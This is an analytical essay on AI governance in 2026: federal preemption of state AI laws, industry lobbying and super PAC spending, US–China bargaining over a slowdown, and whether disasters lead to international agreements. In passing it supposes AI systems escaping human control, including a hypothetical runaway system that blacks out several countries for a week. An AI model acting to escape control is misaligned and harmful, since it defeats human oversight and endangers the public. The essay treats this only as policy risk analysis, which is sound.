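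People on both sides of this dispute want similar safety rules. In the commentary *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer who works on AI risk, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed. Some of the draft's transparency rules came almost word for word from California's law. Bullock also thought a federal agency could write and enforce detailed audit standards far better than any state. But he judged the draft harmful overall because it would displace too many state laws.

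Bullock's main worry was that nobody could say which state laws the draft would displace. Its phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no earlier preemption law, so there was no precedent for how courts would read it. He expected most AI safety advocates, and others such as child-safety groups, to support the draft or stop opposing it if the sponsors could show that it displaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. Like Fernandez and Rodrik's uncertain voters, the child-safety groups might lose nothing but could not be sure. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the industry would use such a provision to get state measures struck down in court.

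Section 9(b) meets much of this objection. It names three subjects and expressly preserves general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. But states would still lose the power to add to developers' duties on the three named subjects. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

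States would also have to trust federal officials to enforce the duties the states received in exchange. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. As with Fernandez and Rodrik's promised compensation, the states would give up something now for a benefit that federal officials might not deliver.

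State laws also make it harder for companies to wait, because a company facing a growing number of different state rules has a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single set. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. A moratorium on state laws with no federal duties attached would have removed this pressure, which gave safety advocates good reason to oppose it even if they ultimately preferred federal rules.

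If the federal law were only a floor, developers would take on federal duties and still have to obey stricter state laws, so they would lose their main reason to support a federal bill. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the value of section 9(b).

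At a public debate on 1 December, Fiefia, Butler and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, agreed that AI needs more oversight. Schruers wanted a harmonised national approach and said preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, and thought courts could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. These positions could be compatible, because federal minimum standards as strict as the strongest state law would give companies nearly uniform rules until a state went further. But Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Butler did not expect one to be signed by then.

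### Lobbying, campaign money and investors

AI companies began lobbying for preemption before the alarm of 2026. In July 2025, Biometric Update's *States push ahead on AI regulation as Congress falters* named Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that wanted national rules to override state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring more staff in Washington, and Nvidia had registered its first in-house lobbyists that March. In May 2026, the industry group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

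Most of the industry's election money went through two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stricter safeguards |
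| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), a tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a lower combined figure for the two sides, $79 million, but covers only House and Senate seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went towards elections.

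Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats during the general election, so its high success rate is weak evidence of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same tactic among cryptocurrency groups, which give modest sums to likely winners to reward loyalty and improve their own win rates. In South Carolina, where the outcome was in doubt, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost.

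The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Other legislators may have taken the result as a warning not to provoke the industry, but it did not put an opponent of regulation in Congress. The result also led OpenAI employees to protest, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

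Even successful candidates did not always support their donors' agenda. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Many of the donors had their own money at stake. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm and gave $25 million each, and Sledge reported that OpenAI's investors helped fund the network. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of its chief executive's resignation in November, which shows how much wealth now depends on AI. A personal scandal caused that fall, so it is not evidence of the cost of safety rules.

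Officials may have financial interests too. Lau and colleagues reported that House Democrats opened an inquiry in November into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, but legislators have a practical reason to want the matter settled before they give the commerce secretary the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers.

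### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry rather than the public. Critics accuse AI companies both of blocking regulation and of asking for regulation that would keep out competitors.

Reasonable evidence supports the first charge. The White House has pursued the national standard that companies lobbied for, and it helped stop a safety bill in a state run by the president's own party. The industry could lose most close races and still prevent a law by persuading the president or a few senators, so its poor election results don't show that it lacks influence.

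But the industry is divided. The side that favoured stricter rules spent more on the elections, by the two networks' own totals. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. Safety advocates opposed the bill even though they wanted its audits, which industry pressure does not explain.

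Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The accusation is plausible because large companies can absorb fixed costs more easily. The FRONTIER Act's two higher tiers have revenue thresholds of $50 million and $5 billion. If compliance cost $10 million, it would take 20% of a developer's revenue at the lower threshold but only 0.2% at the higher one. The bill partly offsets this advantage by exempting small developers from most duties and requiring continuous outside assessment only of the very largest. A developer that grew into the middle tier would still find the audits relatively expensive.

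A rule can help an incumbent and still make the public safer, so a company's motives do not determine whether its proposal is good, but they do affect whether legislators trust it. When the June draft appeared, Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it a disaster that "Big Tech is celebrating". A company's endorsement can lose a bill some of the votes it needs.

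Industry influence probably explains much of why the White House preferred light rules and preemption, but less of why people who wanted federal safety duties could not agree on a bill. Private lobbying leaves few public traces, so it is hard to be more precise. Companies' responses to Trahan's revision should provide better evidence of their motives, because a company that mainly wants binding safety rules can support it, but one that mainly wants relief from state laws has little reason to.

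## Agreement between rival states

An American law does not bind developers in China, so a lasting slowdown would need China's agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

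The two governments could fail to agree on a slowdown because each expects the other to cheat, or because they want different terms. These problems need different solutions, though people often confuse them. Inspectors can catch cheating, but the governments would still have to agree on where to set the limit.

### The temptation to cheat

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. The table gives a hypothetical version for an AI slowdown. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

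| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China slows down, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. The United States therefore races either way. China reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both slowed down. Both may recognise the danger, since it is part of why racing together is worth so little.

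Repetition makes the dilemma easier to escape. Suppose each side slows down for as long as the other does, and races permanently once it catches the other cheating. A side that cheats gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. If $p$ is the chance that each round is followed by another, cheating brings no net gain as long as $p$ is at least 50%. If the cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, the condition becomes $p^3 \geq 0.5$, so $p$ must be at least 79%.

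AI may make the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent to cheating. If a country could cheat for a year and build a system that gave it a lasting military advantage, its rival might have no later chance to retaliate.

The numbers also apply only if winning the race is worth more than a joint slowdown. A government that expected any superintelligence to escape control, as Scher and colleagues do, would value racing alone at far less than 3. Two such governments would not want to cheat, but each would have to be confident that the other shared its view. Recognising the risk can therefore remove the dilemma, but only if leaders believe that winning the race would leave their own country worse off than a joint slowdown.

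### Why a long future cuts both ways

Suppose instead that both governments would keep any agreement they signed, and that they have two to choose from. One preserves the American lead and the other lets China catch up. Both governments would rather have either agreement than none, but each may hold out for the one it prefers.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states nearly always face a bargaining problem and then an enforcement problem, because they have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it. Earlier theorists had tended to sort issues into one type or the other, treating arms limits as a prisoner's dilemma and air traffic rules as a matter of coordination. They had also argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to interact for a long time, because each has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agreed that this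 makes a deal easier to enforce, but he showed that it can also make the terms harder to settle, because a state that will live with a treaty for decades has more to gain from holding out for a better one.

In Fearon's model, two states wait each other out, much like Alesina and Drazen's parties in the dispute over taxes, and then enforce whichever deal the loser concedes. The states discount future benefits at a rate $r$, so a low $r$ means that they care almost as much about later years as about this one. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is

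$$\tau = \frac{d}{r\,(1 + c_1 + c_2 - d)},$$

where $d$ is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal than from the other, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two states' yearly costs of having no deal.

For example, suppose a deal gives the two states a combined benefit of 1 a year, with 0.6 going to the state that gets its preferred terms and 0.4 to the other. Without a deal, each state loses 0.1 a year. A state that cheats on the deal gets 1.5 a year until the other notices.

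| Discount rate | Longest undetected cheating that the deal can survive | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 3.7 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 7.5 years | 4 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles the detection delay the deal can withstand, but it also doubles the time the states take to agree on it.

Greater alarm shortens the wait for a deal but does not eliminate it. If each state's yearly loss from having no deal rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the average wait at a 10% discount rate falls from two years to about thirteen months. That may still be too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

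The model allows only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can agree on something in between. Fearon replies that leaders can find it hard to make new offers when they first have to win over their own agencies and interest groups. An American president who needed Congress to approve a treaty would be in that position.

### What the two sides would have to settle

An AI slowdown that held each country at its current level would favour whoever is ahead. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If both countries stopped where they were, the United States would keep that lead. China would presumably want a ceiling above its current level, so that it could catch up before it had to stop.

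In September, Amodei proposed that the United States stay ahead while it strengthened safeguards, and called for tighter controls on technology exports to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* noted. Chinese officials could reasonably read this as a request that China slow down while it was behind and remain behind.

The choice of what to limit also affects the two countries differently. Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs and require approval and monitoring for any that use between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations. A limit on the computing power used in each run would probably constrain the United States more, since American companies have more of it. A freeze on new chips would favour the United States, because it would preserve the American advantage in chips already installed. Limits on research into better algorithms would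 greatly constrain any developer that makes up for scarce chips with more efficient methods.

The parties would then have to decide who inspects. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check compliance. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A government might accept the limit on training and still refuse to let its rival's inspectors into its data centres.

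### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a catastrophe could in principle replace much of this enforcement. If everyone knows that one more step will ruin them all, nobody gains by taking it. Researchers have tested this idea in experiments with students, using real money.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they faced a 90%, 50% or 10% risk of losing it all, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

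The failures at a 10% risk make sense, because a fair share of €20 was more than the expected loss from not paying. At a 90% risk, it was clearly better for everyone to pay, but half the groups still failed. The players knew the exact target but could not discuss how to meet it.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students communicated by proposing a target for the group and pledging an amount of their own, though neither was binding.

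When the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. Ten of the 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups. It was at least 80% likely in the other four, and a random draw produced it in all of them. Students in these 20 groups proposed higher targets than the others, about 167 chips on average, but bought only about half as many chips. Between 75% and 82% of them bought fewer than they had pledged.

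The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is exactly there, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 return on every chip. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Uncertainty about the threshold thus brings back the prisoner's dilemma that a known threshold removes.

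By the same reasoning, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 50 groups of ten.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
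| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group failed. The results for the first and last rows match those from 2012 very closely, which suggests that Barrett and Dannenberg reused those groups. That would make the two papers not fully independent.

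Nobody knows which AI capability is the dangerous one, or how much training would produce it. Scher and colleagues say they set their limit low for this reason. A government considering one more large training run is therefore in much the same position as a student who does not know where the threshold is. The run would give it a definite benefit and add only slightly to a risk that everyone shares.

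The experiments also suggest that evidence would help most if it showed precisely where a catastrophe would start. Information about the starting point greatly increased cooperation, but only when it was precise, while information about severity made little difference once everyone accepted that the catastrophe would be bad. Tests that narrowed the danger from "some future model" to "one of the next five" might therefore not change any government's behaviour. Milinski and colleagues found that doubt about whether a disaster will happen at all also undermines cooperation, and governments have that doubt about AI too.

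States differ from groups of students in ways that could make agreement either easier or harder. A slowdown depends mainly on two countries at first, and each would bear about half of any shared loss instead of a tenth, so each has more reason to prevent it. States can also inspect, retaliate and renegotiate, which the students could not do after buying their chips. But the students all faced the same costs and the same loss, and none of them could hope to gain by crossing the threshold. A government, however, may believe that the first country to build superintelligence will control it.

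States also act through leaders who are accountable to others. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment with 630 students in which some groups elected representatives to play a social dilemma game for them. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who contributed less and left the fairer players to make up almost all of the shortfall. Elected negotiators may therefore be less cooperative than the people they represent.

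The experiments are therefore good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation between people who all want to avoid crossing it, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely the United States and China are to agree. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that when fear of the threshold is too weak, a treaty needs penalties of its own, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out.

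### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

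China confirmed both measures, but the two governments' accounts already differed slightly. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that China's account also included joint action to prevent the misuse of AI.

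An incident channel is easy to agree on because it largely avoids both problems in Fearon's model. Neither side gives up any capability, and a warning about an escaped system helps the sender as well as the receiver. Governments may still be tempted to hide an embarrassing accident, or one that reveals what a secret model can do.

By 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the AI dialogue with China had been established but that the channel was still being set up. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing methods would not oblige either country to use them.

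Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The American government had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

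The Americans described more agreement than the Chinese text contained. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

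On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a position that is compatible with joint guardrails, though it looked like the opposite. A president can reject worldwide rules and still want an arrangement with one rival. But when only one government has described a commitment, it will struggle to accuse the other of breaking it. Trump and Xi can clarify what they meant in December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida.

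### The United Nations and the AI summits

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with its first meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

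Neither body can order a country or a company to do anything. Wilkinson and colleagues also criticise the UN's habit of deciding by consensus. As with the veto problem in Congress, any of the 193 members can block a text, which tends to reduce it to what the least willing government will accept.

The AI summits that began at Bletchley have produced only voluntary agreements. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risks. In Paris in 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. The first summit focused on the dangers of frontier models, but the later ones gave much more attention to innovation and sharing the benefits, so the growing number of signatures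 doesn't show that governments agree more about safety.

| Result | Legal force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | None | Nothing specific |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | None | Safety frameworks and risk thresholds |
| UN scientific panel | None | Reports on the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | None | Meetings |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No treaty | Talks, and warnings about serious incidents |
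| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but it exempts national security and China has not joined. None of the results in the table limits how capable a model a developer may build.

### Would China pause?

Bessent and other opponents of a slowdown say that China would never join one. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave them some support on 14 September, two days after Amodei's letter. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), and he called for open and inclusive development. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", NDTV Profit reported.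 China also has a motive to keep developing AI because it is behind.

But Guo did not reject a mutual slowdown. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* shows that the question he was answering also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) treated his answer as a response to the proposed curbs on China. A government could object to those curbs but accept equal limits on both countries.

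Other Chinese statements have been more favourable to joint action. Xi brought up human control of AI at both summits. In September he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China is also promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and wants AI to be governed under the UN, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance*.

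These statements are weak evidence of willingness to pause, because China gives up almost nothing by making them. In the prisoner's dilemma, China does best if the United States slows down and China does not. A government that planned to cheat would therefore call for safety just as strongly as a sincere one. Trump drew roughly this conclusion in September, saying of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading."

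His remark is hard to reconcile with the argument that a slowdown is pointless because China opposes it. Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States, whose president had just promised that it was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other a specific slowdown with equal limits and inspection, so the claim that China would refuse is untested. China's reply to such an offer would be much better evidence than its reply to an American executive's letter.

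### Whether verification could break the deadlock

In a March 2026 Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues judged enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China. The United States has most of the leading companies and sees no reason to restrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller powers mostly want access to the technology, and many are reluctant to support strict rules that might endanger that access.

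Wilkinson and colleagues add that governments could check little even if they were allowed to. Companies hold most of the information about their own models, and regulators lack the staff and computing power to test them independently. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which the paper says is less than major laboratories spend in a week. Without a shared assessment of the risk, states would also dispute whether anyone had broken an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore expect rapid progress only after a crisis.

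Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers. Governments could trace chips from the factory, watch for heavy electricity use, make surprise inspections and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. This partly answers China's objection, since an inspector can count chips and monitor their use without receiving a copy of the model.

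Verification does not completely answer the objection. Scher and colleagues admit that it could leak sensitive information, and inspectors with constant physical access to a data centre would have many chances to learn secrets. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually reduce the need for visits, but engineers still have to develop these. The ban they propose on some AI research would be much harder to check than a limit on chips, because researchers can develop an idea without a large data centre. Verification may also become less feasible with time, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

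Verification would help most by easing the fear of cheating, and so would help answer Bessent's argument that the Chinese won't pause. It would do little about Trump's reluctance to give up a lead, because he would lose that lead under an equal ceiling even if both sides observed it honestly. Verification could even prolong the negotiations at first. In Fearon's model, states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they do not expect to hold, so the two governments would begin to negotiate in earnest over who may catch up, and by how much, only once both trusted the inspectors.

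## Whether a disaster or near miss produces agreement

Many people who doubt that governments will agree on AI measures in calm times expect a frightening event to change that. They call such an event a warning shot, meaning that it reveals a larger future danger without being the catastrophe itself. For example, a runaway AI system might black out several countries for a week before engineers regained control. They think politicians neglect AI risk because it is abstract, and that the blackout would make the danger undeniable and lead governments to agree.

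The last step of this argument again depends on recognition leading to agreement. A blackout would probably convince many doubters, but governments would still have to choose a remedy, get it past the veto players and share its costs. Past disasters give some evidence of how often governments manage this.

### What a shock supplies

The American political scientist John Kingdon proposed the best-known model of how such moments work in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He built on an earlier theory of organisations, the "garbage can" model. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this theory problems, solutions and decision-makers often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly separately:

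1. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to see as problems. A worrying statistic, complaints about an existing programme or a sudden disaster can draw their attention to one.
2. The policy stream contains proposals. Specialists in agencies, universities and think tanks work on these for years, often before anybody in power wants them. The proposals that last tend to look workable, affordable and acceptable.
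3. The politics stream contains the public mood, the pressure from interest groups and the question of who holds office.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Somebody still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe them as people who invest time, energy and resources in showing that their preferred solution fits a current problem. Kingdon warned that if they are too slow, they "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (quoted in *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*).

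A disaster directly supplies only the problem. It may also change the public mood, but it does not produce a bill or remove a hostile president. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, the disaster researcher Thomas Birkland says that his original models concentrated on the features of the event and left out the state of the other two streams, policy and politics.

Kingdon designed the model to explain which subjects get onto the agenda, which is only a step towards passing a law. The model is also easy to fit to any case afterwards, because once a law has passed, a researcher can always say that the streams came together. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles that applied the model between 2014 and 2022, and report complaints that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. The model is therefore more useful as a checklist than for forecasting.

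### Three nuclear accidents and a hole in the ozone layer

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operators' mistakes partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The American nuclear regulator then tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and by December the power companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules but negotiated no treaty. The accident had exposed faults in American regulation that the United States could fix on its own.

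The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within three weeks, both sides in the Cold War had proposed similar remedies. On 5 May, G7 leaders called for a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents, and on 14 May, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an early warning system.

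Both sides already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency assistance in the two years before the disaster. Its experts turned these into two draft conventions over the summer. Member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* took effect on 27 October 1986, thirty days after just three states had agreed to be bound. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. A state must report the time, place and nature of an accident that could send dangerous amounts of radiation across a border. This duty covers only listed facilities and activities, and the IAEA notes that reporting any other nuclear accident is optional.

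Governments could agree quickly partly because the convention requires almost nothing of a state until that state has an accident, and it doesn't require anyone to make a reactor safer. States did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994, and that one relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and imposes no penalties.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. The accident received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents. The IAEA's members endorsed an action plan within about six months, but it was voluntary. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety in a way that could have forced expensive improvements to old reactors. The United States, which has more reactors than any other country, was among the opponents. In February 2015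 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

Fukushima may have produced no treaty partly because a treaty adopted after Chernobyl already required governments to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident. The measures still to be agreed would have demanded more of governments.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Negotiations under the UN Environment Programme began in 1982 and led in March 1985 to a convention that promised cooperation but required no cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after that report and 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

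The protocol at first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Amendments from 1990 onwards turned the cut into a complete phase-out. The world has since eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances, compared with 1990. The modest first requirement helped because it gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which made the next cut cheaper. In other cases, a modest law can sometimes block a stricter one, as the gridlock model of Congress shows.

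Alarm over the ozone hole was not the only reason governments signed the treaty. The hole worried the public, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, and negotiators relied mainly on the older theory. The decisive Antarctic measurements came out shortly after the signing. Industry had also changed its position. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it began to support international limits.

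### What separates the successes from the failures

Five conditions might explain why some alarms lead to international agreements: a suitable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are aligned, and somebody has a solution ready. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each case met these conditions.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone hole |
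|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not until after the treaty |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Yes, mostly in the future |
| Aligned interests | No | Yes, on warnings | No, on costly upgrades | Mostly, by 1987 |
| Ready solution | For domestic reform | Yes, on warnings | Yes | Partly |
| Binding agreement | None | Two conventions in 5 months | None | Cuts in 28 months |

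All four cases had an institution, so having one cannot explain why two succeeded and two failed. A clear cause was not enough for success after Fukushima, and the ozone negotiators succeeded without full proof. In the two successes, unlike the failures, the harm crossed borders and interests were aligned.

Aligned interests are hard to test as a condition for agreement, because the easiest way to tell that governments' interests were aligned is that they agreed. For Chernobyl there is independent evidence, since the G7 and Gorbachev had asked for similar measures months before they had a text. The response to an AI disaster would be easier to predict from this condition if rival governments had publicly asked for the same measure before negotiations started.

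Two of the crises that Wilkinson and colleagues examine suggest that existing institutions help governments agree after a crisis. In May 2017, WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. The harm crossed borders, but no international body had both the jurisdiction and a prepared response. Britain reorganised how it handles cyberattacks, while very little changed internationally. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hurt all the major economies at once, and they had finance ministries, central banks and the G20 to work through. They set up the Financial Stability Board as the successor to an existing forum and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, although countries with little say in the negotiations had to accept the results.

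This evidence is thin. Five conditions, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four. People who write about AI use these cases because they are famous, well documented and ended differently, so a success rate of two in four doesn't show how often alarms lead to treaties. Most alarms that led to nothing are probably forgotten. The cases are also not independent. Three come from one industry with one international agency, and the institute that American power companies founded after Three Mile Island became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl.

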